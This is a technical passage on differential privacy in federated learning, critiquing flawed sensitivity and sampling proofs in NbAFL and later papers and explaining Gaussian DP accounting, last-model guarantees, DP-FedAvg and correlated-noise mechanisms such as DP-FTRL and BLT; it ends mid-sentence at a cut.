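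*DP-FedSOFIM* (2026) uses the first option in federated learning. Each client clips every record's gradient to length at most C_g and averages the clipped gradients over its |D_i| records. Replacing one record changes their sum by at most 2C_g, so the average changes by at most 2C_g/|D_i|. Unlike the similar formula in NbAFL, this bound is correct, because the client averages one bounded vector per record.

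### The cost of the safe bound

The simulation illustrates how much the missing factor matters. It divides 60,000 images among 50 clients, so m = 1,200. The network has 784 inputs, 256 hidden units and 10 outputs, so d = 203,530 parameters, including the constant terms. The length of the noise vector is typically √d ≈ 451 times the standard deviation of the noise on each parameter.

With the published formula, the total noise on the broadcast has a standard deviation of 0.062C/1,200 and a length of about 0.02C. With the safe value of 2C in place of 2C/m, the standard deviation is 0.062C and the length about 28C. The clipped average has a length of at most C, so the published noise is a small disturbance, but the safe noise would be at least about 28 times as long as the average.

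More clients would reduce the noise. At L = 1 and otherwise the same settings, it takes about 3,100 clients to bring the noise down to length C, and by then the clients' own noise exceeds the amount required for the broadcast. The extra noise also provides a client-level guarantee, because a sensitivity of 2C per client holds even if the client replaces its entire dataset.

Differential privacy must hold for the worst pair of datasets, and the unusual record is often the one that most needs protection. An ordinary image among 1,200 probably hardly ever moves a trained network by anything like 2C, and 2C may be far too pessimistic for this network, but neither point justifies the published formula. *Federated Estimation of Loading Spaces in Tensor Factor Models under Differential Privacy* (2026) faults earlier work in its own area for a milder version of this mistake, which is scaling the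 noise to a sensitivity bound that holds with high probability instead of one that holds for every replacement. Underestimating the sensitivity is more serious than overestimating it, because it can void the guarantee rather than only reduce accuracy. *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2025) therefore describes underestimation as the critical failure when setting the noise.

### A repair for convex losses

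The proximal term that the proof ignores can restore the division by m. Suppose that every per-record loss f_j is convex and that its gradient never exceeds length G. Treat the last broadcast v as fixed, since the adversary has already seen it. The client minimises

J(w) = (1/m) Σ f_j(w) + (μ/2)‖w − v‖².

Let J′ be J after one record changes, which turns one loss f into f′. Let a be the minimiser of J and b the minimiser of J′.

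The gradient of J is zero at a, and the gradient of J′ is zero at b. At b, the two functions differ only in the changed record, so

∇J(b) = (1/m)(∇f(b) − ∇f′(b)).

Each gradient on the right has length at most G, so ‖∇J(b)‖ ≤ 2G/m. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) uses the same bound on how much one record can change a client's average gradient.

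The proximal term makes J at least as steeply curved as a parabola with curvature μ. Moving a distance r away from the minimiser therefore produces a gradient of length at least μr. Since the gradient at b is at most 2G/m, the distance between the minimisers satisfies

‖a − b‖ ≤ 2G/(μm).

Clipping never pushes two vectors further apart, so this is also the sensitivity of the clipped parameters. For the broadcast, multiply it by p_i.

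In the median example, suppose μ = 1 and the last broadcast is 0. With three records at −1 and two at 1, the minimiser is now −0.2 instead of −1. Changing one record from −1 to 1 moves it to 0.2. This shift of 0.4 equals the bound 2G/(μm) with G = 1 and m = 5. Without the proximal term, the same change would move the minimiser from −1 to 1.

At the client's minimiser, the gradients of the data loss and the proximal term cancel, so the client can move at most G/μ from the last broadcast in one round. The sensitivity is 2/m times this maximum distance. A larger μ therefore reduces the noise but also slows each client's progress. For convex losses, the published noise is sufficient whenever G/μ is at most C.

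The same technique works outside federated training. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) chooses a clipping threshold by minimising an average loss with an added quadratic term. Its bound is also inversely proportional to the number of users, but its constant is twice what the argument above would give.

Three conditions limit the repair:

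- The client must find the minimiser almost exactly. If it stops where the gradient of J still has length τ, its answer may be τ/μ away from the true minimiser. Two such errors add 2τ/μ to the sensitivity, and this part is not divided by m. With 1,200 records, τ has to be far below G/1,200 for the extra term to be negligible.
- The gradient bound must hold for each record. The convergence analysis by Wei and colleagues assumes a similar bound, but only for the client's average loss.
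- The loss must be convex, or the proximal term must be strong enough to make J convex anyway. If gradients change by at most ρ per unit of distance, choosing μ above ρ suffices, and the sensitivity becomes 2G/((μ − ρ)m). The simulated network has a hidden layer of rectified linear units, whose gradients jump, so no such ρ exists.

If a client takes a single gradient step of size η on its average loss, starting from the same broadcast, the results on neighbouring datasets differ by at most 2ηG/m. This bound does not require convexity, and the client can enforce G by clipping each record's gradient. With several local steps, each step after the first starts from two slightly different points and may move them further apart. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* tracks this difference from step to step. For smooth convex losses and small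 enough steps, the difference carried over from earlier steps does not grow, and each step adds at most 2ηG/m, so the total after k steps is at most 2kηG/m.

### The formula in later papers

Yuan and Wang (2024) still used the faulty bound after the first objection to it had been published. In their paper, *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Privacy-Aware Client Sampling in Federated Learning*, clients choose their own privacy budgets in exchange for payments. The appendix derives a sensitivity of 2C/|D_i| from the minimiser of a client's loss, with only the parameters clipped, and the formula for the noise variance divides by |D_i|². A client with 1,000 records would therefore add noise with a thousandth of the standard deviation that clipping alone justifies.

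Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning*, train a personal model for each client alongside the shared one. They repeat the exchange of "minimise" and "average" in full and reach the same 2C/|D_i|. In their algorithm, though, the client takes one gradient step from the broadcast model rather than minimising, then clips the parameters and adds noise. The single-step bound therefore applies directly, and the published noise would be sufficient if the step size times the largest per-record gradient did not exceed C. Clipping each record's gradient would guarantee this.

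Yuan and Wang's scheme is harder to justify. They also write the local update as a gradient step, but the single-step bound does not cover their experiments, which run five or ten passes through the local data per round, often with deep networks.

### An audit that exposed a similar error

*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) examined a comparable mistake in code for backpropagation clipping. This method limits the signals passing through each layer of a network during training and adds noise to each layer's gradient. The implementation reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a stated guarantee of ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, an ε about 30 times better than the state of the art.

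To test the claim, they took an image from outside the training set, gave it a wrong label and stamped a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST alone and another 100,000 on MNIST plus this image. They guessed that a model had trained on the image if its loss was below 2.64, which was true of 4,922 of the models that had trained on it and 174 of those that had not.

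The ratio between these counts is about 28, but at ε = 0.21 it should be at most about 1.23, apart from a tiny allowance for δ. Even after a generous margin for chance, the results implied an ε above 2.79, more than ten times the stated value. Tramèr and colleagues used far more models than they needed, since 1,000 would have refuted the claim with 99% confidence in about eight hours on one GPU.

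The loss function averaged over the batch of 4,096 examples, which divided each example's signal by 4,096 before the code applied the clipping bound. The code then divided the sensitivity by 4,096 again, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, but the model was much less accurate with the correct sensitivity. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar errors.

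They recommend a quick check, which the faulty code failed. If one example can change a batch's gradient by at most s, then the gradient of a batch of B examples cannot be longer than B × s.

NbAFL's bound is wrong but passes this check. Under the bound, replacing all m records one at a time can move the parameters by at most m × 2C/m = 2C, which is also the most that clipping allows. The check limits the total movement but not how much of it one record can cause. In the median example, replacing every −1 with 1, one record at a time, moves the median by 2 in total, and a single replacement causes all of that movement.

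An audit could expose such an error at a small ε, but not at the values used in the NbAFL simulations. With 100,000 models per dataset, comparing counts cannot demonstrate an ε much above ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5, so the audit could not refute a claim of ε = 50 even if the server had added no noise.

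## Adding up the privacy loss over many broadcasts

Each broadcast gives an observer another noisy measurement of the same clients' data. Suppose the clients' average stays at 1.4 for 100 rounds and the server adds fresh noise with standard deviation 1 each time. An observer who averages the 100 broadcasts can estimate the clients' average with a typical error of 0.1. In general, T broadcasts reveal as much as one broadcast with noise smaller by a factor of √T, so the noise on each broadcast has to grow with √T to keep the total privacy loss constant. Wei and colleagues make it grow with T instead, which adds five times as much noise as necessary at 25 rounds and 100 times as much at 10,000.

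### From adding ε to exact accounting

Their rule comes from basic composition. If one release satisfies (ε₁, δ₁)-DP and another satisfies (ε₂, δ₂)-DP, the two together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-DP. This holds for any kind of noise, so it has to cover the worst case, where every release reveals as much as its ε permits. With Gaussian noise that hardly ever happens, because some broadcasts are evidence for the true dataset and others are evidence against it.

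Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) accounts for this cancellation. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) use it for most of their tutorial, *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*. A procedure is μ-GDP if using its output to tell any two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. An attacker who initially considers the two datasets equally likely can then guess correctly at most 69% of the time at μ = 1 and 93% at μ = 3.

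A Gaussian release with sensitivity Δ and noise σ has μ = Δ/σ. For T releases, stack the broadcasts into one long vector. Changing one record moves each of the T parts by at most Δ, so by Pythagoras's theorem it moves the whole vector by at most √T·Δ. The total is therefore μ = √T·Δ/σ, and the noise required is

σ = √T·Δ/μ.

In training, a changed record also alters later broadcasts indirectly, because every round starts from the previous model. Pillutla and colleagues show that this indirect effect adds no privacy loss if the noise is Gaussian and the sensitivity bound holds for every possible history of broadcasts. The observer already knows the history, so only the new information in each round adds to the privacy loss. Pillutla and colleagues warn that the indirect effect can't be left out of the calculation this way for every kind of noise.

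The exact conversion back to ε and δ, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, is

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

The exact conversion from Gaussian DP's μ to (ε, δ) is valid for every ε, unlike the simple Gaussian formula. For a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ over 100 rounds, the total μ is about 0.268, so the noise must be √100/0.268 ≈ 37 times the sensitivity. Basic composition, with both ε and δ divided by 100, requires 572 times the sensitivity. Zero-concentrated DP, another common framework, assigns each Gaussian release a loss of μ²/2, where μ is the value for that release, and adds these losses up. The noise needed for a fixed total loss therefore also grows as √T over T rounds.

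Exact accounting also shows that NbAFL's failure to divide δ among the broadcasts is harmless for ε below 1, where the simple formula is valid. With the published noise, σ = cTΔ/ε, the total is μ = ε/(c√T), which is never larger than the μ = ε/c of a single release with the intended ε and δ. The excess noise from the factor T more than makes up for the omission.

In the example with 50 clients, 25 rounds, ε = 50 and δ = 0.01, the noise on the broadcasts gives μ ≈ 3.2, assuming the published sensitivity is correct. At δ = 0.01 this corresponds to ε ≈ 12, a much stronger guarantee than the advertised 50, but an attacker could still guess correctly about 95% of the time.

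### The server's share of the noise

The √T rule applies to exposed uploads as well, which changes how much noise the server has to add. For the same μ on both channels, each client needs σ_U = √L·Δ_U/μ. Averaging over N clients reduces this to √L·Δ_U/(μ√N). The broadcast needs √T·Δ_U/(μN), so the server has to supply

σ_D = Δ_U·√(T − LN)/(μN) if T > LN, and σ_D = 0 otherwise.

The published threshold was T > L√N, which for 50 clients with one exposed upload each meant that the server had to add noise after seven rounds. It now has to do so only after 50. The sensitivity cancels out of the comparison, so the threshold is the same whether one record can move an upload by 2C/m or by the safe value of 2C. The table gives the server's share of the noise variance for N = 50 and L = 1.

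| Rounds, T | Noise growing with T | Exact accounting |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92% | 0% |
| 50 | 98% | 0% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 75% |

At 25 rounds, ε = 50 and δ = 0.01 correspond to μ ≈ 8.0. In units of C/m, the broadcast needs noise of 0.025 and each upload needs 0.25. The published upload noise was half that, which is too small at this ε. Averaging reduces the uploads' noise to 0.035, which is more than the broadcast requires. The total noise on the broadcast falls from 0.062 to 0.035, even though the clients add more. But with the safe sensitivity, the noise vector would still be about 16 times as long as the clipping bound C, down from 28.

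If every upload is exposed, as when clients do not trust the server, L equals T and the server never has to add noise. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* covers this case. Each client adds noise in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, which gives μ-GDP against the server. Against an outsider who sees only the aggregates, the parameter is μ/√N, about a seventh of μ with 50 clients. Against a participant, who can subtract their own noise, it is μ/√(N − 1).

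### Picking clients at random

A client that sits out a round loses nothing in it, and if nobody knows whether it sat out, the uncertainty protects it in every round. Suppose the server includes each client with probability p, independently of the others, and keeps its choices secret. Take some possible broadcast, and let a be its probability if client A sits out and b its probability if A takes part. Suppose the noise guarantees that b is at most e^ε · a. With A in the federation, the broadcast has probability (1 − p)a + pb, which is at most (1 + p(e^ε − 1))a. Without A, it has probability a. The loss for the round is therefore not ε but

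ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)),

and δ falls to pδ. This effect, privacy amplification by sampling, is large only if the noise is already strong. At p = 0.4, an ε of 0.1 becomes 0.041, but an ε of 10 only becomes 9.1. At p = 0.001, the first falls a thousandfold, while the second is still 3.1.

An observer who knows that A took part can compare b with a directly, so A's privacy loss is the full ε. Sampling therefore adds no privacy in a small consortium whose members know the schedule. NbAFL's eavesdropper listens to uploads as well as broadcasts, so Wei and colleagues have to assume that it cannot tell who sent each upload.

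In a large federation, the server has trouble choosing phones at random because it can pick only from those available at that time of day, which are not a uniform sample of all phones. Pillutla and colleagues conclude that privacy arguments based on random sampling are infeasible in this setting.

Training in a data centre also often breaks the assumption of independent random sampling. Most software shuffles the data and processes it in order, yet researchers have commonly reported the ε for independent random sampling. Pillutla and colleagues consider this unacceptable in real applications, because shuffling can give weaker protection as well as being harder to analyse. The practice is tempting because counting the benefit of sampling raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points at ε ≈ 7 in one image-classification test they cite.

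A limit on how often each client takes part is easier to enforce. Each phone can record the last round it joined and wait a fixed number of rounds before joining again. With independent noise, only the rounds in which a client takes part count towards its privacy loss, so the number of those rounds replaces T in the √T rule. Over 2,000 rounds with a gap of 100, a phone takes part at most 20 times. The noise then has to grow by a factor of √20 ≈ 4.5 instead of √2,000 ≈ 45, even if everyone knows who took part in each round.

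### The one-sided proof in NbAFL

Wei and colleagues use sampling to reduce the server's noise when it picks K of the N clients in each round. Their Lemma 4 lets each broadcast have a loss of bε/T before sampling, instead of ε/T, where

b = −(T/ε) · ln(1 − (N/K)(1 − e^(−ε/T))).

The simulations used N = 50, K = 20, T = 25 and ε between 50 and 100. With these values of N, K and T, the logarithm is defined only if ε is below −25 ln 0.6 ≈ 12.8. At ε = 50, its argument is about −1.16. The lemma sets the server's noise to zero for all the simulated values of ε. At ε = 50, it would do so for any run of up to 97 rounds, however many uploads the eavesdropper caught.

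The ratio of an output's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets must be at most e^ε and, because the datasets can be swapped, at least e^(−ε). The proof states both limits but mistakenly enforces only the lower one.

Sampling alone keeps the ratio above the lower limit of e^(−50). In the proof's model, a client skips each round with probability 0.6, and its data then have no effect, so the ratio cannot fall below 0.6 in one round or below 0.6²⁵ ≈ e^(−12.8) over all 25 rounds. But only noise can prevent an output from being far more than e^50 times as likely under one dataset as under the other.

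To stay within the upper limit, the loss per round before sampling can be at most ln(1 + (N/K)(e^(ε/T) − 1)), which comes from inverting the sampling formula. The two limits compare as follows for the simulated numbers of clients and rounds:

| Total ε | Loss per round allowed by Lemma 4 | Loss per round allowed by both limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| 50 | no limit | 2.83 |

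At ε = 1 the error is small. At ε = 10 the lemma gives less than half the necessary noise, and at the simulated values of ε it requires no noise from the server.

With one exposed upload per client, the clients' averaged noise at ε = 50 is 0.028 C/m. Under the paper's own rule for adding up rounds, the corrected bound requires 0.110 C/m, so the server should have added about 0.106 C/m. Exact accounting confirms the shortage. For a client that the server picks ten times, which is the average, the noise gives μ ≈ 11.4, so δ at ε = 50 is about 0.88 instead of 0.01, again with the published sensitivity. The runs with 20 clients therefore had too little noise for their stated ε, which makes sampling look better than it should in the paper's comparisons. The same logarithm appears in the paper's convergence bound for sampled clients, so that bound is also undefined at these settings.

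Correcting the direction would not fully repair the lemma, because its proof treats a round without the client as if it had the same distribution as a round with the client's original data. If the server leaves out one of the 20 clients, another takes its place, and the average can move by as much as 2C/20 = 0.1C. The clients' noise is only about 0.00002C per parameter, because Wei and colleagues scaled it to hide one record out of 1,200. An attacker who knows the other data, as differential privacy assumes, could therefore work out from the broadcast who took part. The client would then lose the privacy benefit of sampling, which depends on keeping the choice of clients secret.

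Picking whole clients at random therefore strengthens a client-level guarantee, but generally not a record-level one. For record-level protection, each client can instead draw a random batch from its own records in every step. Record-level noise is then enough, because it only has to hide whether one record was in the batch.

### Guarantees for the last model only

Under the √T rule, any fixed amount of noise eventually fails if training continues long enough. The loss can level off, however, for someone who sees only the final model. A model with one parameter shows why. Suppose each round computes

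w_t = c·w_{t−1} + x + noise,

where c is between 0 and 1 and x depends on the data. Gradient descent on a squared loss has this form. Let changing one record shift x by s, and let the noise have standard deviation σ. After T rounds, the final model has shifted by s(1 + c + … + c^(T−1)), and its noise has variance σ²(1 + c² + … + c^(2(T−1))). Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives

μ_last = (s/σ) · √[(1 + c)(1 − c^T) / ((1 − c)(1 + c^T))].

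As T grows, this approaches (s/σ)√((1 + c)/(1 − c)). At c = 0.9, the limit equals the loss from 19 fully visible rounds. The loss stays bounded because the influence of early rounds fades while each new round adds fresh noise.

An observer who has every broadcast can undo the fading by subtracting c·w_{t−1} from w_t, which leaves x plus that round's noise. Over T rounds this gives T independent noisy measurements of x, so μ is (s/σ)√T. With s/σ = 0.1 and c = 0.9, the two observers compare as follows.

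| Rounds | μ, last model only | μ, every model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 3.16 |

Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024) proved in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* that the formula for the last model also holds for noisy gradient descent on any smooth, strongly convex loss. A strongly convex loss curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola. Here c is the factor by which a gradient step is certain to shrink the distance between two models.

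The proof compares two training runs on neighbouring datasets by constructing a third. The third run starts identical to one of the two, moves gradually towards the other, and coincides with it in the last round. Each round adds privacy loss only for the part of the gap it closes, and the shrinking steps keep the rest of the gap small. The standard proof, by contrast, has to account for every round since the start.

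For loss functions that are convex but not strongly convex, Bok and colleagues need to confine the parameters to a bounded region, because otherwise the privacy loss keeps growing. They left non-convex loss functions, including those of neural networks, as an open question.

They also calculated ε for a logistic regression on MNIST, with a penalty on large parameters that makes the loss strongly convex. At δ = 10⁻⁵ and 200 passes through the data, composition gave ε = 83.8 and the new bound gave 7.6. The new bound had risen from 4.3 at 50 passes, so it had not yet levelled off. Test accuracy rose from 90.1% at 50 passes to 91.4% at 200.

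### The claim for federated neural networks

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024; presented at ICLR 2026) claim in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* that the privacy loss also levels off for non-convex training losses. Clients take several local steps with clipped gradients and add noise to the parameters they upload. The stated aim is to protect the model that the server sends back to clients, but the theorems compare only the last models of two runs, so even if correct, they would not cover a participant who kept the earlier broadcasts.

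With a constant step size, the theorem fails even for the last model. Let g be the largest factor by which one round of local training can multiply the distance between two models. For k local steps of size η and a gradient that changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, g = (1 + ηρ)^k. Sun and colleagues' bound on the privacy loss is √((g + 1)/(g − 1)) times the privacy loss from one round, so it falls as ρ rises. But ρ is only an upper limit, so a loss function that satisfies ρ = 0.1 also satisfies ρ = 10. The theorem would therefore give the same training run a stronger privacy guarantee under the weaker assumption.

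A linear training loss is a counterexample. Its gradient never changes, so it satisfies the assumption for every ρ and behaves like the one-parameter model with c = 1. After T rounds, the shifts add up to Ts and the noise has standard deviation √T·σ, so the last model alone gives μ = √T·s/σ. With g = 1.1, the claimed ceiling is 4.6 times the privacy loss from one round, but the true privacy loss after 100 rounds is 10 times that from one round. Adding a wavy term in a second parameter makes the training loss non-convex without changing the result. The paper's theorem for local training with a proximal term has the same form and fails for the same reason.

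Sun and colleagues' results for step sizes that shrink from round to round do hold. If the step size in round t is η/t, one record can move the broadcast by at most 1/t as much as in the first round. After T rounds, the squared losses add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T² times the first round's squared loss, and this sum never exceeds 2 − 1/T. Ordinary composition is therefore enough to give their bound of √(2 − 1/T) times the first round's loss for all the broadcasts together. However, by round 100 the clients can move the model only a hundredth as far per round as in the first, while the noise stays the same size. Sun and colleagues used a schedule of this kind in their main experiments, where the measured distance between models also stopped growing.

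### Who can rely on a last-model guarantee

A last-model guarantee suits people who receive only the finished model, such as a hospital outside the consortium or the customers of a diagnostic service. It applies only if the loss function meets the conditions of the proof and everyone who saw the earlier models keeps them private. A consortium can state two privacy figures for the same run. In the one-parameter example, after 1,000 rounds, they would be μ = 0.44 for outsiders and μ = 3.16 for members who received every broadcast.

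A phone that joins only occasionally falls between the two. Each model it receives becomes a new known starting point, and the privacy loss between that model and the next one it receives is again at most the ceiling. If it receives v models, its total loss is at most √v times the ceiling, or about 0.97 for five models in the example. Phones that pool their broadcasts count as a single observer, and enough of them together will have seen every round.

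## Noise on the parameters, on the update, or correlated across rounds

Each broadcast model is the starting point for the next round, so its noise can carry over into every later broadcast. If the server keeps only the last noised broadcast, noise builds up during training. Keeping a clean copy of the model prevents this, but each broadcast then needs much more noise. Over 2,048 rounds in which each client takes part once, the two designs have the same error in their worst round. Adding noise that partly cancels earlier noise reduces this error about thirteenfold. This advantage shrinks as clients take part more often, and disappears if every client takes part in every round.

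### Clipping the parameters or the update

Wei and colleagues add noise to the averaged parameters, while many later systems add it to the averaged update. These are the same operation if the server keeps only the last noised broadcast, because the averaged parameters equal that broadcast plus the averaged update.

The methods differ in which vector each client clips. In NbAFL, a client limits the length of its whole parameter vector to C, which keeps its parameters inside a ball of radius C around zero. A client that clips its update to length S keeps its parameters inside a ball of radius S around the last broadcast. The required noise depends on the size of the ball. Moving the centre does not weaken privacy, because the adversary already has the last broadcast. One round usually changes a model only slightly, so S can be much smaller than C.

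*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) describes a next-word prediction model that represents each of 10,000 words by a vector with an L2 norm of 1. Together these vectors have a norm of 100, so the model's parameters have a norm of at least 100. The clients clipped their updates to a norm of 15. Clipping the parameters instead, without distorting the model, would require a bound of at least 100 and therefore at least 6.7 times as much noise.

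### DP-FedAvg step by step

McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, DP-FedAvg, adds client-level differential privacy to federated averaging. A round works as follows:

1. The server includes each client independently with probability q and sends the current model to those it picks.
2. Each client trains on its own data in small batches. After every batch, it checks how far its parameters have moved from the model it received. If the distance exceeds S, it clips the change to that length.
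3. The client uploads the change, Δ_k.
4. The server multiplies each change by the client's weight v_k, which grows with the client's number of examples up to a maximum of 1. It adds up the results and divides by qV, where V is the total weight of all clients, including those it did not pick.
5. The server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zS/(qV) to every parameter of this average, where z is the noise multiplier, and adds the noisy average to the current model. The result is the next broadcast.
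6. A privacy accountant adds the round's loss to the running total.

In step 4, the server divides by the expected total weight of the sampled clients rather than their actual total weight. Adding one client therefore changes only the sum, by at most S, so the sensitivity is S/(qV). If the server divided by the actual weight, adding a client would also change the denominator. For that version, McMahan and colleagues could only bound the sensitivity by 2S/(qV_min), where qV_min is a minimum they impose on the denominator. In their tests, the fixed denominator worked just as well.

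A fixed denominator also works better for updates than for parameters. If the denominator is set for 100 equally weighted clients but only 90 participate, dividing the sum of their updates by 100 makes the step 10% shorter, whereas dividing the sum of their parameters by 100 would shrink the whole model by 10%.

The number of clients per round largely determines whether the model can tolerate the noise. With 100 clients, S = 20 and z = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 per parameter. The model has 1.35 million parameters, so the noise vector has a norm of about 232, compared with at most 20 for the average update. McMahan and colleagues found that this much noise destroyed the model's accuracy. With 5,000 clients and S = 15, the standard deviation falls to 0.003 and the norm to about 3.5. For this setting, they estimated an accuracy of 17.49% after 5,000 rounds, compared with 17.62%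 without clipping or noise. To save computation, they got the 17.49% estimate from a run with the same noise but only about 100 clients per round, after checking in another setting that the number of clients hardly affected accuracy.

For 5,000 clients per round, drawn from a dataset of 763,430 Reddit users, the stated guarantee is ε = 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁹. This guarantee depends heavily on keeping the random choice of clients secret. An average user takes part in about 33 of the 5,000 rounds. If an observer knows which rounds, the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives μ ≈ 5.7 and an ε of about 50. A phone network that cannot sample its clients at random therefore needs another way to reduce the noise.

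### Keeping a clean copy on the server

Suppose instead that the server keeps a clean model, adds each round's average update to it, and broadcasts a copy with fresh noise. The clients train from the noisy copy but upload only their updates, because averaging their parameters would carry the noise back into the clean model. Each broadcast then contains only that round's noise.

The drawback is that a client's contribution stays in the clean model. If an update in the first round moves the model by Δ, it moves all T broadcasts by Δ. By the √T rule, each broadcast therefore needs noise √T times as large as a single release would.

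To compare the two designs, let one unit be the noise that a single release of the average update would need for the same privacy. Suppose each client takes part once in 2,048 rounds. With independent noise on the updates, one unit per round is enough, because each client affects only one update. But after t rounds the model contains t independent draws of noise, with a combined standard deviation of √t units, so the last broadcast has an error of √2,048 ≈ 45.3 units. With a clean copy, every broadcast has an error of 45.3 units.

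Adding noise to the updates and keeping a clean copy of the model give the same error in the worst round. Over all rounds, however, the root-mean-square error is 32.0 for noise on the updates and 45.3 for the clean copy, according to Pillutla and colleagues. The clean copy is also a security risk, because anyone who steals it gets an unprotected model. A server that stores just the last noised broadcast holds only what the clients have already received.

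### Cancelling part of the earlier noise

The server can produce the same broadcasts as the clean-copy design by adding noise to the updates. In each round it adds fresh noise z_t and subtracts the previous round's noise, z_{t−1}, so only the newest noise remains in the model. Storing z_{t−1} is equivalent to keeping a clean copy, since subtracting it from the last broadcast recovers the clean model.

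A compromise is to subtract only a fraction λ, so that the noise on the update is

z_t − λz_{t−1}.

After t rounds, the noise in the model is z_t + (1 − λ)(z_1 + … + z_{t−1}). Setting λ = 0 gives independent noise on the updates. With λ = 1, only the current round's noise z_t remains, as when the server keeps a clean copy of the model and adds noise only to what it broadcasts.

An observer who knows λ can undo the cancellation by adding to each noisy update λ times the result for the previous round. This leaves independent noise in every round, but it also carries each client's contribution forward. A contribution of size 1 appears as 1 in its own round, λ in the next, then λ², and so on. The Euclidean length of this sequence approaches 1/√(1 − λ²), and the noise must be large enough to hide the whole sequence.

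Pillutla and colleagues show that λ = 1 − 1/√T balances the two effects well. For 2,048 rounds, λ is about 0.978. Each z_t then has to be 4.8 times as large as for a single release, but the noise left in the last broadcast is only 1.41 times as large as one z_t, so the error is about 6.8 units, down from 45.3.

### Writing the broadcasts as running sums

The same trade-off has a general form. Each broadcast model is the starting model plus the sum of all average updates so far. If the average updates are the rows of a matrix G, these sums are the rows of AG, where A has ones on and below its diagonal and zeros above. For three rounds, the rows of A are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1).

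Now split A into a product of two matrices, A = BC. (This C has nothing to do with the clipping bound.) With independent noise Z, the server releases

B(CG + Z) = AG + BZ.

The noise Z has to hide a client's effect on CG. For a client that takes part once, the largest possible effect is proportional to the length of the longest column of C. Multiplying by B is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but it makes the noise in each broadcast proportional to the length of the corresponding row of B. The worst-round error is therefore proportional to the length of B's longest row times the length of C's longest column. Without random sampling of clients, the privacy analysis reduces to hiding CG, as *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) notes. With sampling, the privacy calculation is more complicated, but the noise can be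 smaller.

Independent noise on the updates corresponds to B = A and C = I, where I is the identity matrix. With the clean copy, B = I and C = A. In both cases, A contributes a factor of √T and I contributes a factor of 1.

A more even split uses the square root of A, the matrix that gives A when multiplied by itself. For three rounds, its rows are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1, 0) and (3/8, 1/2, 1). In general, the entries going down the first column are

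c_0 = 1, c_t = c_{t−1}(2t − 1)/(2t).

For 2,048 rounds, the squares of these entries add up to 3.49, so the longest column and the longest row both have length 1.87. The worst-round error is the product of these two lengths, about 3.49 units. To produce this noise, the server subtracts half of the previous round's z, an eighth of the z from two rounds back, a sixteenth of the z from three rounds back, and smaller and smaller fractions of older ones.

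Doubling the number of rounds multiplies the error of independent noise by 1.41 but adds only about 0.22 to the error of the square-root method. The square-root method leaves little room for improvement, since the lowest error that Pillutla and colleagues found by numerical optimisation for 2,048 rounds is 3.18.

### DP-FTRL and tree aggregation

Training with correlated noise often goes by the name DP-FTRL, after an optimisation method called follow-the-regularised-leader. At each step, that method chooses the parameters w that minimise

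s·w + ‖w − w_0‖²/(2η),

where s is the sum of all gradients so far, w_0 is the starting model and η is the step size. If nothing else restricts the parameters, the solution is w_0 − ηs, exactly where ordinary gradient descent would have arrived. The server therefore needs only a private estimate of the running sum. In federated learning, each client's whole update takes the place of a gradient, as in the language-model experiments in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (2023).

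DP-FTRL's main practical advantage is that it does not need random sampling. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) say in *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* that it and its matrix-based successors can handle arbitrary patterns of participation. Google built on DP-FTRL to launch a language model trained on user data with a formal client-level guarantee. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as the first such launch.

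Early versions used tree aggregation, a technique from 2010 for publishing running counts. The rounds are the leaves of a binary tree, and each node above them holds the sum of the updates beneath it. The server adds noise to each node once. To get the sum of the first seven updates, it adds the noisy totals for rounds 1–4 and 5–6 to the noisy update from round 7, so the result contains three draws of noise instead of seven.

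With 2,048 rounds, any running sum needs at most 11 nodes. A client that participates once affects 12 nodes, from its leaf up to the root, so the noise on each node must be √12 times as large as for a single release. The worst-round error is therefore at most √(11 × 12) ≈ 11.5 units. Later refinements make better use of the noisy totals, and the tree variant that Pillutla and colleagues tested reached 6.4. The one-parameter scheme with λ = 0.978 is almost as good, at 6.8.

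### Storage and computation

The optimised matrices require a lot of computation. For the last of 2,048 rounds, the server must combine 2,048 noise vectors, each as long as the model. It can regenerate each vector from a short random seed instead of storing it, but even for a model with 1.35 million parameters, this means generating about 2.8 billion random numbers for one broadcast. The server must keep the seeds secret, because anyone who has them can remove the noise.

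Buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) noise avoids most of this work. A Toeplitz matrix, such as the square root of A, has the same entry all the way along each diagonal. BLT approximates these entries by a sum of a few exponentially decaying sequences. The server keeps one buffer m_i, the size of the model, for each sequence. In every round it computes the correlated noise

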